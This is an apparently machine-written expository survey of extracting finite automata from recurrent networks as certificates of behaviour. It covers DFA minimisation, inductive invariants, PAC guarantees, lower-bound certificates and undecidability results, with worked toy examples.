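# Finite automata extracted from sequence models as certificates of behaviour

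## What an extracted automaton is and what a certificate must show

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and changes state at each symbol. Researchers can often build one from a trained neural network that processes sequences, such as a recurrent network or a transformer, and propose this extracted automaton as a description of the network's behaviour. A trained network is a large collection of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them, whereas an automaton with a few dozen states fits on a page, and standard software can compare it with other automata or test it against a formal requirement. The results of this analysis apply to the network only if something establishes how the automaton and the network are related. A certificate does this. It is an object with a procedure for checking it, and a successful check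 proves a stated claim about the network on a stated set of inputs.

Researchers began extracting automata from neural networks in the 1990s by dividing a network's internal states into regions and sampling the transitions between them. Later methods learn the automaton by querying the network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) lists methods derived from the early approach that produce weighted and probabilistic automata, and presents a new method for very large or infinite sets of input symbols.

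### Words, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite, nonempty set of letters. A word is a finite sequence of letters, and the empty word is the sequence of length zero. A language is any set of words. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. It accepts a word if reading the word from the start state ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

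A DFA for the language of words over {0, 1} with an even number of 1s needs two states, Even and Odd. Even is both the start state and the only accepting state. The letter 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the letter 1 switches it. On the word 0110 the machine passes through Even, Even, Odd, Even, Even and accepts. On 10 it ends in Odd and rejects. One state is not enough, because a one-state machine gives every word the same output. In general, each regular language has exactly one DFA with the fewest states, up to the names of the states, called the minimal automaton. Merging states that accept exactly the same continuations produces it.

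Some languages have no DFA. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of valid XML documents, in which every opening tag needs its own closing tag. Tags can nest to any depth, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot track unlimited depth.

Other machines produce output as they read, not just a yes or no at the end. A Moore machine attaches an output to every state. The machine above becomes one if it prints "even" or "odd" after each letter. A finite-state transducer attaches an output to each transition instead. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses transducers as controllers that move over an unbounded grid. The current state and the symbol in the current cell determine what the controller writes, where it moves and which state comes next. One of the paper's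 hand-designed controllers has 15 states and can simulate Turing machines, the standard idealised model of a computer, because the grid supplies the memory that the controller lacks.

DFAs are easy to analyse because they are finite. To compare a DFA of m states with one of n states, a program runs both from their start states on the same letters and records every pair of states it meets, of which there are at most mn. If one machine accepts and the other rejects in some pair, the letters that led there form a distinguishing word. If no such pair turns up, the machines agree on every word. Model checking, the automatic testing of a system against a formal specification, uses much the same search. As Khmelnitsky and colleagues note, tools can compile regular expressions and formulas of temporal logic into DFAs, so a requirement such as "some closing tag eventually follows every opening tag"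 can be turned into a DFA and compared in the same way.

### A recurrent network as a transition system

A recurrent neural network also reads a word letter by letter. It carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one letter to the next. Khmelnitsky and colleagues define the network by a start vector h₀, an update function f and a readout function g. On a word a₁…aₙ it computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, a_t) for t = 1, …, n, and then outputs g(hₙ), which is 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

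In the simplest design, the update multiplies the old vector and the current letter by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate. Each letter is encoded as a vector with a 1 in that letter's position and 0s elsewhere. The start vector corresponds to a DFA's start state, the update to its transition function and the readout to its accepting states. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) accordingly treats a recurrent network as an automaton whose state set may be infinite.

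*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the most direct extraction procedure. It treats every hidden vector the network reaches as a state, uses the network's own update to find the transitions, and records the network's output for each state, which gives a Moore machine. The procedure is sound because if two words lead to the same vector, adding the same letters to both produces the same vectors and outputs. It finishes only if the network keeps returning to vectors it has already visited.

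The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, as a worked example in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows. The network has two hidden units, each either 0 or 1, and reads the letters a and b. The first unit switches on at the first a and stays on; the second does the same for b. All four combinations occur, so the automaton has four states. With n letters and one unit for each, the same design gives 2^n states.

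In practice, each number in a hidden state has many bits, but finitely many. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states as a proposition that a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of d numbers of b bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(bd) states, one for each bit pattern. Every recurrent network on a computer is therefore a finite automaton in principle. This has almost no practical value because the automaton has too many states to list. Ten 32-bit numbers allow 2^320 patterns, about 2 × 10^96, and a machine that listed a billion of them per second would need more than 10^79 years. Networks often use far more than ten numbers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained networks on random automata of at most 30 states and gave each layer 20 hidden units per automaton state, or up to 600 numbers. At 32 bits each, 600 numbers allow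 2^19,200 patterns in one layer, although 30 states are enough to describe the language.

Most of the 2^(bd) patterns may never occur. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) examined a small gene-finding network with a recurrent layer. A language model had written the network's weights directly. A search from the network's start state found only three reachable states, which were enough to determine its behaviour on DNA strings of any length, read in a fixed frame. The work needed to produce a certificate therefore depends less on the number of possible patterns than on how many states the network can reach and how many of those behave differently.

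A network's definition also includes its arithmetic. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore restrict their fixed-precision results to one fixed order of evaluation. When values are borderline, the same weights can form different transition systems on different hardware. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that their certificates require 32-bit or wider arithmetic with standard rounding, and that some common settings, including automatic conversion to 16-bit numbers, void them.

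This account does not apply directly to transformers, which carry no fixed-size hidden vector and look back over the whole word. In the model that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, every fixed-precision transformer still has an equivalent finite automaton, though the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the transformer's.

### Two claims that need separate proofs

Someone may run a model checker on an extracted automaton to conclude that the network is safe. That conclusion rests on two claims: that the automaton meets a specification, such as accepting only permitted words, and that the network behaves as the automaton does. A model checker can settle the first claim without running the network.

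An automaton extracted from a network can agree with it on short words and disagree on longer ones. Suppose a toy network's hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0. The letter 1 sets h to 1 if it was below ½, and to 0 otherwise. The letter 0 multiplies h by 0.98. The network accepts a word if h is below ½ at the end. Among short words, it accepts exactly those with an even number of 1s, because h is 0 after an even number of 1s and close to 1 after an odd number. But 0.98^35 is about 0.493, so the network also accepts a 1 followed by thirty-five 0s, even though that word has an odd number of 1s.

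An extraction method that tried only short words would return the two-state machine with Even and Odd. Suppose the specification is that every accepted word has an even number of 1s. The two-state machine meets it, and the proof is trivial, but the network violates it. The network's minimal automaton has 36 states, with one for an even count or an odd count that has worn down after 35 0s, and 35 for an odd count followed by between zero and thirty-four 0s. A more extreme example is a DFA with no accepting states. It accepts nothing, so it meets every specification of the form "accept only permitted words", and anyone can propose it as a description of any network.

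Khmelnitsky and colleagues identify the two ways that checking a property on an extracted automaton can mislead. The automaton may satisfy the property when the network does not, because it only approximates the network. A reported violation may also be spurious, because the automaton accepts the offending word while the network rejects it. Running the network once on that word is enough to detect a spurious violation, but there is no comparable check for a network that violates the property when the automaton satisfies it.

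Together, the two claims establish a result about the network. For a one-sided specification, the second claim can be weaker than equality. If the automaton accepts every word the network accepts, and every word the automaton accepts is permitted, then the network accepts only permitted words. The automaton may also accept words the network rejects, as long as those words are permitted.

In recent work, Papazov and colleagues trained neural controllers to do arithmetic and to simulate Turing machines, extracted discrete controllers from them, and gave eight proofs that the extracted controllers match the target algorithms exactly. For the neural controllers themselves, they proved equality only under additional stability assumptions, which they supported with experiments.

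### Four strengths of the second claim

"The network behaves as the automaton does" can mean that the two agree on all words, on all words up to some length, on random words with high probability, or on a test set. Different evidence would refute each of these claims.

The strongest claim is that the network and the automaton agree on all words, and a single word of any length on which they differ refutes it. Testing cannot prove this claim, because there are infinitely many words, but an inductive invariant can. An inductive invariant assigns a set of hidden states to each automaton state so that the start vector lies in the start state's set, every letter carries each set into the set of the correct next state, and the readout on each set agrees with the automaton's output. By induction on word length, the network and the automaton then agree on every word. The toy network has such an invariant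 in exact arithmetic. The "even, or worn down" state is assigned all values from 0 up to but not including ½, and each of the other 35 states is assigned the single value 0.98^j, where j is the number of 0s since the last 1. The proof consists of 72 transition checks (36 states, two letters), 36 output checks and one check of the start. The two-state machine has no such invariant, because it disagrees with the network.

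Equality up to length n covers only words of at most n letters, so only a distinguishing word within that length refutes it. The two-state machine and the toy network agree on all 68,719,476,735 words of up to 35 letters and first differ at length 36. An exhaustive check to length 35 would therefore correctly certify that they are equal up to that length. A certificate can sometimes cover every input in a domain without running each one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a feed-forward network for the checksum of 16-digit card numbers on all 10^16 digit strings in a tenth of a second, by tracking the 145 intermediate values that can arise as the digits accumulate. Any such certificate applies only within its domain, and the network's output may not show that an input lies outside it. For example, the gene finder built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues treats an unknown letter as "not in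 a gene".

Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the automaton and the network disagree on at most a fraction ε of words from a stated distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate words by drawing letters independently and stopping with a fixed probability p before each one, which makes the average length 1/p − 1. Their guarantee counts only words that the network accepts wrongly. For a single automaton fixed in advance, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) sampled words without a disagreement are enough. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, as in their experiments, that is about 15,200 words.

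Refuting a PAC guarantee requires showing that disagreements make up more than ε of the stated distribution, so a single word is not enough. Suppose p is 0.01, so that words have 99 letters on average, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The toy network errs only on words that contain thirty-five 0s in a row, and at most about two random words in a billion do. The two-state machine would almost certainly pass the test, and the resulting guarantee would be true. The network would still violate the specification on infinitely many words, and a person who can choose the input could cause an error by picking any one of them.

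These two middle strengths are not strictly ordered. Equality up to length n implies a PAC guarantee only if words longer than n are rare enough in the chosen distribution. In the example above, n would have to be at least 756 for longer words to make up less than 0.0005 of the total. A bounded proof covers rare short words that sampling misses, but it doesn't cover faults in words longer than n, which sampling can catch if they are common.

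Agreement on a test set is the weakest of the four. It implies nothing about words outside the set. For example, Papazov and colleagues recount that the Neural GPU, a network from 2015, handled random binary arithmetic problems 100 times longer than those in its training data, but later tests exposed failures on symmetric inputs and on inputs with long carries. Random numbers seldom contain long carries, so Papazov and colleagues add to their random tests every pair of operands that each repeat a single digit. This makes such failures harder to miss, but the test is still finite. A test set supports a PAC guarantee only if someone fixed the automaton first and then drew enough words independently from the stated distribution.

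## Theory of cost: merging equivalent states gives the smallest automaton

The toy network whose single number h shrinks by 2% at every 0 has an exact certificate of 109 checks, because its minimal automaton has 36 states. An automaton with the same behaviour but fewer states needs fewer checks. For DFAs, a theorem from the 1950s gives the minimum number of states for a given behaviour, and fast algorithms find an automaton of that size.

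### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

Two words x and y are equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation z, L contains both xz and yz or neither of them. When L is the set of words with an even number of 1s, the words 0 and 11 are equivalent. The words 0 and 1 are not equivalent because, with the empty continuation, L contains 0 but not 1.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a language L is regular exactly when it has finitely many equivalence classes. In *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence*, Martens states the corollary that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for L.

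One half of the proof shows that if L has N classes, every DFA that recognises L has at least N states. Pick one word from each class. In a DFA with fewer than N states, two of these words, x and y, must lead to the same state, so for every z the DFA either accepts both xz and yz or rejects both. But x and y come from different classes, so for some z exactly one of xz and yz is in L, and the DFA is wrong about one of them.

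The other half builds a DFA with exactly N states, one for each class. The start state is the class of the empty word. From the class of x, the letter a leads to the class of xa. A class accepts if its words are in L. The transitions are well defined because if x and y agree on all continuations, they agree on those that begin with a, so xa and ya are equivalent. After reading a word w, the machine is in the class of w, so it accepts exactly when w is in L.

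Someone who has extracted an automaton has a DFA but no separate description of L. All the words that lead to one state of a DFA are equivalent, so each reachable state belongs to a single class. Two states are in the same class when every continuation gives the same output from both. Deleting the unreachable states and merging each class into one state gives the quotient automaton. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010) note in their survey of the algorithms, *Minimization of automata*, that the quotient accepts the same language and has no equivalent states left, which makes it the minimal automaton.

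The construction carries over to Moore machines, with the outputs of the states in place of accept and reject. Carrasco and Yovine (2026), in *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences*, extend it to systems in which only some letters may follow a given prefix, as when a grammar restricts what a language model can generate. Two states are then equivalent if no continuation permitted from both of them tells them apart. (Random machines of this kind, they prove, very probably have no equivalent states to merge.)

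### Partition refinement

A program could look for equivalent states by running every pair of states on all words up to some length. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) describes this as a "terrible algorithm". With n states, a simple argument shows that words of up to n² letters are enough, but for 36 states and two letters there are more than 2^1296 such words. Edward Moore's algorithm sorts all the states into blocks at once:

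1. Put the accepting states in one block and the rejecting states in another.
2. For each state, record its own block and the block to which each letter leads.
3. Split the blocks so that two states stay together only if their records match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round splits nothing.

After h rounds, two states are in the same block exactly when no word of at most h letters distinguishes them. This is true at the start because the empty word distinguishes accepting states from rejecting ones. It stays true because a word of h + 1 letters is one letter followed by a word of h letters, so checking which block each letter leads to covers every word of h + 1 letters. Once a round splits no block, no later round will either, and the blocks are the equivalence classes.

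With k letters, each round takes at most a constant multiple of kn steps, written O(kn). The algorithm starts with two blocks, can end with at most n, and gains at least one in every round that splits a block. So at most n − 2 rounds split a block, and the worst-case running time is O(kn²). The minimal automaton of the toy network is a worst case. Its odd-count states differ only in how many more 0s they need before the network accepts. Round 1 splits off the state that needs one more 0, round 2 splits off the state that needs two, and so on for all 34 rounds.

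Most automata take much less time to minimize than the worst case. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) proves an average running time of O(n log n). Berstel and colleagues report a later bound of O(n log log n), averaged over all complete DFAs with n states.

John Hopcroft's algorithm has a better worst-case running time, O(kn log n). It keeps a list of splitters, each a block W paired with a letter a. For each splitter, it finds the states from which a leads into W, then splits every block that contains both such states and others. When a block P splits, the algorithm updates the list for each letter. If P is still on the list with that letter, both parts replace it. Otherwise, the algorithm adds only the smaller part with that letter.

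The smaller part is enough because the algorithm has already separated the states that lead into P from those that do not. Among the states that lead into P, those that do not lead into the smaller part must lead into the larger one. Using the smaller part also makes the algorithm fast, because each time a state returns to the list with the same letter, its block is at most half the size it had when the algorithm last processed it. A block of n states can halve only about log₂ n times, or about 20 times for a million states. Berstel and colleagues call this the most efficient algorithm known for DFAs in general. They also describe Dominique Revuz's linear-time algorithm for automata without cycles, which are enough for claims about words of bounded length.

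### A counter modulo 6

For example, a DFA with states 0 to 5 can count the 1s in a word modulo 6. Reading a 1 moves it from state r to r + 1, or from 5 back to 0. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose first that states 0 and 3 accept. Moore's algorithm starts with the blocks {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The letter 1 takes states 2 and 5 to accepting states and states 1 and 4 to rejecting states, so the larger block splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. States 0 and 3 stay together because the letter 1 takes them to 1 and 4, which are in the same block. The next round splits no blocks. Merging the states in each block gives a three-state automaton that counts 1s modulo 3. The original DFA also tracked whether the count was odd or even, which never affected its output.

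Now suppose only state 0 accepts. The initial blocks are {0} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. State 5 splits off first, because reading a 1 takes it to state 0. States 4, 3 and 2 split off in later rounds, which leaves state 1 on its own. All six states remain, although the transitions are the same as before. Whether the counter can be reduced therefore depends on which states accept as well as on the transitions.

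Which states can merge also depends on the transitions. Suppose the six states instead record the word's value as a binary number modulo 6, so the letter b moves the machine from r to 2r + b. States r and r + 3 have the same successors, because 2(r + 3) and 2r differ by 6. If only 0 accepts, state 1 merges with 4 and state 2 with 5, leaving four states.

### Three costs of a certificate

Each certificate discussed here has a table describing the extracted automaton, a comparison of the automaton with the specification, and a link between the automaton and the network. Suppose the automaton has n states and an alphabet of k letters, and the specification is a DFA with m states.

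The transition table of a DFA with n states and k letters has nk entries, one next state for each state and letter. The full description also includes the start state and the outputs. Comparing this DFA with one that has m states involves running both together and visiting at most nm pairs of states.

The link is an inductive invariant, with its set of hidden states for each automaton state. It must meet one start condition, an output condition for each state and a transition condition for each state and letter, or 1 + n + nk conditions in all. The count follows directly from the definition. For the counter that accepts at 0 and 3, with a two-state specification, the costs are:

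| Cost | Formula | Six-state counter | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table entries | nk | 12 | 6 |
| State pairs, at most | nm | 12 | 6 |
| Link conditions | 1 + n + nk | 19 | 10 |

If only state 0 accepts, minimisation saves nothing and the costs stay at 12, 12 and 19.

The table shrinks in proportion to the number of states, but the comparison may not, because nm is only an upper limit on the number of pairs that a search reaches. For example, if the specification accepts words with an even number of 1s, the six-state counter reaches only six pairs with it, since the count modulo 6 determines whether the count is even. The minimal automaton also reaches six, because each remainder modulo 3 can occur with an even or an odd count. Minimisation halves the limit but leaves the number of pairs reached unchanged. It can never increase that number, since every pair in the reduced search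 comes from at least one pair in the original.

Minimisation also adds a restriction to the link conditions: in an invariant for a minimal automaton, the sets of hidden vectors for different states cannot overlap. If one vector lay in the sets of two states, the network's future outputs from that vector would have to match both, so the states would be equivalent, and a minimal automaton has no two equivalent states. In an unreduced automaton, sets can overlap only if their states are equivalent.

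### Work that minimisation leaves in place

Partition refinement starts from a complete DFA, so an extraction method must first build the unreduced graph, which can be far larger than the result. Recall the recurrent network with one on/off unit for each letter, where each unit switches on when its letter first appears. With 20 letters, the network reaches 2^20 = 1,048,576 hidden states, and the full DFA has 20,971,520 transitions. If the readout uses only the first unit, the minimal automaton has two states, "first letter seen" and "first letter not seen". The certificate is then short, but a method that lists every hidden state must build all 1,048,576 before merging them into two.

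Merging states reduces the number of transition conditions, but it does not necessarily make each one easier to check. This is an inference from the definition of an inductive invariant. Each condition must hold for every vector in a set, which may be infinite, under the network's nonlinear update. Merging leaves the update unchanged and makes the sets larger and possibly harder to work with.

Suppose a network counts 1s modulo 6 by storing the remainder in one number, with an error of at most 0.1. It accepts when the number is near 0 or near 3. The merged state {0, 3} corresponds to two separate intervals, from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 2.9 to 3.1. A single interval covering both would also contain 1 and 2, where the network rejects, so the output condition would fail. The proof therefore has to check each interval separately, which turns the three output conditions into six checks and the six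 transition conditions into twelve. With the start condition, that makes 19 checks, the same number as before the merge.

Another network with the same behaviour might store the count modulo 3 directly. It would need only the ten conditions, each on one interval. The two networks have the same minimal automaton, so we cannot tell from its size which network will be harder to verify.

Merging equivalent states preserves an existing proof that links the network to the automaton. If an invariant assigns a set of network states to each state of the unreduced automaton, the unions of the sets within each equivalence class form an invariant for the merged automaton. Papazov and colleagues rely on a similar transfer for their controllers. A verifier can therefore prove the link on whichever automaton has the simpler sets and use the smaller automaton for everything else.

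### How long a distinguishing word can be

Partition refinement also shows that if two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, some word of at most m + n − 2 letters distinguishes them. Moore's algorithm can treat the two DFAs as a single transition table with m + n states. It starts with two blocks and ends with at most m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split anything. Two states that are still together after that many rounds are equivalent. The start states are not equivalent, so they must have separated by then, which means that a word of at most that many letters distinguishes them.

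*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the bound this way, using the lemma that any two distinguishable states of an n-state DFA differ on some word of at most n − 2 letters. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) notes that searching pairs of states gives only the weaker bound mn − 1, and that m + n − 2 is the best possible. The toy network's 36-state minimal automaton and the two-state machine reach the m + n − 2 bound, since the shortest word on which they differ has 36 letters.

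If two DFAs with m and n states agree on every word of up to m + n − 2 letters, they agree on all words, so testing can in principle prove them equivalent. Over an alphabet of k letters, this requires testing (k^(m+n−1) − 1)/(k − 1) words. For two DFAs of 30 states each over two letters, that is 2^59 − 1, or about 5.8 × 10^17 words, which would take about 18,000 years at a million words per second. Searching pairs of states decides whether the two DFAs are equivalent after checking at most 900 pairs.

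That search needs the transition tables of both machines. A tester who can only run a network on words doesn't have its table, and can't use the length bound without knowing an upper limit on the number of states in the network's minimal automaton. For a network that carries ten 32-bit numbers, the number format guarantees only a limit of 2^320 states, so the tester would have to try words of more than 2^320 letters.

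Random automata need much shorter words to tell states apart than this worst case does. In the random automata that *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) studies, a word of logarithmic length is enough to show any difference between two classes of recurrent states, which the machine keeps revisiting. Finding differences in random automata is therefore weak evidence that a method would find them in machines like the toy network, where a difference shows only on one long word.

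A long distinguishing word also explains little, so Martens proposes using a small DFA as the explanation instead. In an example adapted from his, two machines read words over a single letter. One has eight states and rejects words of length 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on. The other has nine states and rejects words of length 0, 8, 15, 22 and so on. They first differ at length 15, which is again m + n − 2. A shorter explanation is that the eight-state machine accepts every word of odd length and the nine-state machine does not. A two-state DFA can recognise the odd-length words. Finding the shortest distinguishing word takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an explanatory DFA with at most k states exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

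### Certificates that no smaller DFA exists

A minimal DFA shows that its number of states is sufficient, but proving that fewer would not be enough takes a different certificate, which comes from the lower-bound half of the Myhill–Nerode proof. *Certifying DFA Bounds for Recognition and Separation* (Kupferman, Lavee and Sickert, 2021) describes its basic form. A certificate that no DFA with k states accepts L consists of k + 1 words from different equivalence classes and, for every pair of them, a continuation that distinguishes the two. For each pair, a checker only needs to confirm that exactly one of the extended words is in L.

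Such a certificate shows that five states are not enough for the modulo-6 counter that accepts only at 0. Its six words are the empty word, 1, 11, and so on up to 11111. Appending 6 − j ones distinguishes a word of i ones from a longer word of j ones. The longer word then has six 1s, which the counter accepts, and the shorter one has between one and five, which it rejects. Every extended word is a string of one to six 1s, so six outputs are enough to check all 15 pairs.

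This argument does not require L to come from a known DFA, so it applies directly to a network. For the toy network, it uses the empty word and the words made of a 1 followed by zero to thirty-four 0s. Running the network on these 36 words and on a 1 followed by thirty-five 0s, 37 runs in total, proves that no DFA with 35 states or fewer, including the two-state machine, matches it on all words. However, no number of runs alone can prove that the 36-state automaton is correct.

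Kupferman and colleagues also turn the certificate into a game, which makes it shorter. One player, Prover, claims to have a DFA with k states for L, and the other, Refuter, supplies letters. After each letter, Prover must name the state the supposed DFA has reached. Refuter can restart from the beginning at any time. Refuter first plays the k + 1 inequivalent words. Prover has only k states, so it must give two of the words the same state. Refuter then plays the distinguishing continuation after each of those two words, and Prover either contradicts an earlier move or gives the same answer for a word in L and a word outside it.

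A certificate written in advance has to cover every pair of words that Prover might confuse. If the minimal automaton has N states, the certificate's length is at most O(k²N), while the game needs only O(k² + N) moves. Kupferman and colleagues prove that both bounds are tight, using languages whose minimal automata have 2n + 3 states. For n = 100, the minimal automaton has 203 states, and their argument shows that a written certificate against 202 states needs at least 504,900 letters. Their strategy for the game finishes within 42,021 moves.

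For a one-sided specification, the automaton may also accept permitted words that the network rejects, so it can be smaller than the network's minimal automaton. Suppose a network behaves as the modulo-6 counter that accepts only at 0, and the specification permits only words with an even number of 1s. The two-state machine with states Even and Odd accepts every word the network accepts and only words the specification permits. With this machine, the link has seven conditions instead of 19. The output condition is also weaker, because the network must reject on all hidden states assigned to Odd but may accept or reject on those assigned to Even.

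Finding the smallest DFA whose language lies between two given languages is harder than minimisation, however. Kupferman and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a DFA with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even when DFAs for both languages are given. The classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem no longer determine the answer, because the DFA may accept or reject words that the specification permits but the network rejects. A refuter can still certify that k states are too few, with an interaction of length O(k²s + k(N₁ + N₂)), where s is the number of letters and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of states in the two minimal automata.

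### Descriptions shorter than the minimal DFA

The minimal automaton is the smallest DFA for its language, but other formats can describe the same language in less space. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for one letter, and it accepts a word if at least one of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. For the words whose n-th letter from the end is an a, a nondeterministic automaton needs n + 1 states. On each a, it can either stay in its start state or enter a chain of states that counts the letters that follow. Every DFA for this language needs at least 2^n states, because its state must record which of the last n letters were a.

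Saving states with a nondeterministic automaton makes the result harder to check. Berstel and colleagues note that minimal nondeterministic automata are not unique, so two correct extractions may look different. If two nondeterministic automata are not equivalent, the shortest word that one accepts and the other rejects can be exponentially long in their numbers of states, according to Demaine and colleagues.

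Another format keeps all the states but stores fewer transitions. Programs that scan network traffic for malicious patterns use very large DFAs, in which many states have nearly identical rows in the transition table. If a state has no entry for a letter, the program follows that state's default transition to another state and looks up the letter there. With 256 letters, two states that agree on 250 of them normally need 512 entries. With a default transition they need 263: a full row of 256 for one state, and six exceptions plus the default for the other. Looking up one letter may then take several steps, so these machines are called delayed DFAs.

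*Hardness and Approximation for Compressing Deterministic Finite Automata* (Bille, Gørtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest delayed DFA is NP-hard. The standard method forbids default transitions from forming a cycle. However, a cycle is valid if each letter has an entry in at least one of its states, and allowing such cycles can save space. The paper shows that the standard method's output is at most 3/2 times the smallest possible size, and that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 3/2 for some automata.

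Default transitions shrink only the certificate's transition table. The delayed DFA has the same states and the same next state for every letter, so the comparison can still visit nm pairs and the inductive invariant still has 1 + n + nk conditions. A verifier could reduce the work of checking the link only by proving several transition conditions at once, for example by showing that a letter sends the hidden states of many automaton states into the same set. Whether this is possible depends on the network's update function, and a compressed table does not prove it.

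## Theory of limits: networks with no small automaton or no complete check

The toy network with the shrinking number has a 36-state minimal automaton and a short proof that the automaton matches the network. Other networks have no such certificate, for one of three reasons. The network's behaviour may not be regular, so no DFA matches it on all words. It may be regular but have a minimal automaton too large to write down. Or a small automaton may match the network exactly, but no algorithm can reliably confirm the match with a reasonable amount of computation, or at all.

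### Behaviour that is not regular

Suppose a recurrent network has two hidden numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. The letter a adds 1 to x, the letter b adds 1 to y, and the network accepts when x = y. In exact arithmetic, it accepts the words with equally many a's and b's. No two of the words a, aa, aaa and so on are equivalent, because adding i b's to a run of i a's gives an accepted word, but adding them to a run of any other length does not. The language therefore has infinitely many equivalence classes, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no DFA accepts the same words as this network.

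An extraction method could still return a DFA that looks right. For example, a DFA with 1,002 states can track the difference between the two counts from −500 to 500 and reject any word in which the difference ever leaves that range. It agrees with the network on every word of up to 1,001 letters but fails on 501 a's followed by 501 b's, and a DFA with more states would still fail on some longer word.

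In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the same network is a finite automaton. The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2^24) leaves it unchanged, and each counter stops there. The pair (x, y) can take (2^24 + 1)² values, or about 2.8 × 10^14, and no two of these are equivalent. If two pairs differ in x, enough b's bring both y's to the limit, and the right number of a's then brings only the larger x to the limit, so the network accepts from one pair and rejects from the other. Rounding therefore turns a behaviour with no DFA into one whose minimal DFA has that many states. Searching them at a billion states per second would take more than three days, and marking each visited state with a single bit would need 35 terabytes of memory.

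### Why no algorithm decides emptiness

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a network accepts any word. A network that accepts none is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects every word, so emptiness is the simplest case of equivalence between a network and an automaton. Bollig proves that no algorithm solves this problem for all recurrent networks with rational weights and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0.

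His proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Each letter stands for a pair of binary words. The problem asks whether some nonempty sequence of letters makes the first words, joined in order, equal to the second words joined in the same order. For example, let a stand for the pair (10, 101) and b for (11, 1). The sequence ab is a solution, because both sides give 1011. Bollig uses a version in which every binary word starts with 1, and builds a network that accepts exactly the solutions:

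1. Turn a binary word into a number. Start with p = 0, and on each bit u replace p with (p + u)/2. The word 1011 gives ½, ¼, ⅝ and finally 13/16, which is the word written backwards as a binary fraction, 0.1101. Since every word starts with 1, every fraction ends in 1, and different words give different numbers.
2. Carry out this update with a probabilistic automaton, which chooses its next state at random with fixed probabilities. Two states are enough, and p is the probability of being in the accepting one. The bit 1 moves the automaton there from the other state with probability ½, and the bit 0 moves it away with probability ½.
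3. Build one such automaton for the first words and another for the second words, so that each letter triggers the updates for all the bits of its word. Call their acceptance probabilities p₁ and p₂. A third automaton combines them into ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂), which equals ½ exactly when the two joined words are the same. In the example, the sequence ab gives ½, and a alone gives 5/16.
4. Store the third automaton's state probabilities in the hidden vector of a recurrent network, and let the network accept when the acceptance probability is exactly ½.

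A simple recurrent network applies the same weight matrix to its hidden vector whatever the letter, but the automaton has different transition probabilities for each letter. In the last step, Bollig therefore copies the states so that each copy has incoming transitions for only one letter, and puts all the probabilities into a single matrix. A constant of −1 lowers every entry of the new hidden vector to 0 or below, and the current letter adds 1 back to the entries for its own copies. The ReLU units set the other entries to 0, so the hidden vector is exactly the automaton's state distribution after each letter.

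A program that decided emptiness would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem. The result also covers networks that accept at or above a threshold. For these, Bollig replaces the acceptance probability q with q(1 − q), which reaches ¼ only at q = ½.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every network. It doesn't rule out proofs for individual networks, such as the inductive invariant of the toy network. A program can also list all words and run the network and a proposed automaton on each, and if the two differ, it will eventually find a distinguishing word. What cannot exist is a method that always confirms equality when they agree. (A related theorem by Papazov and colleagues shows that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length for controllers on an unbounded grid.)

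The proof depends on exact arithmetic, because p needs one more binary digit for each bit read. In 32-bit floating point, p rounds to 1 after twenty-five 1s, so twenty-five 1s and twenty-six 1s give the same value. The proof also depends on the choice of hidden unit, since emptiness is decidable when the hidden units output only 0 or 1. Such a network has only finitely many hidden vectors, and a program can search them all. Bollig leaves the proof of decidability as an exercise.

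### Equivalence and distance for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each word rather than accepting or rejecting it. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units and a probabilistic automaton that generates words assign the same probability to every word.

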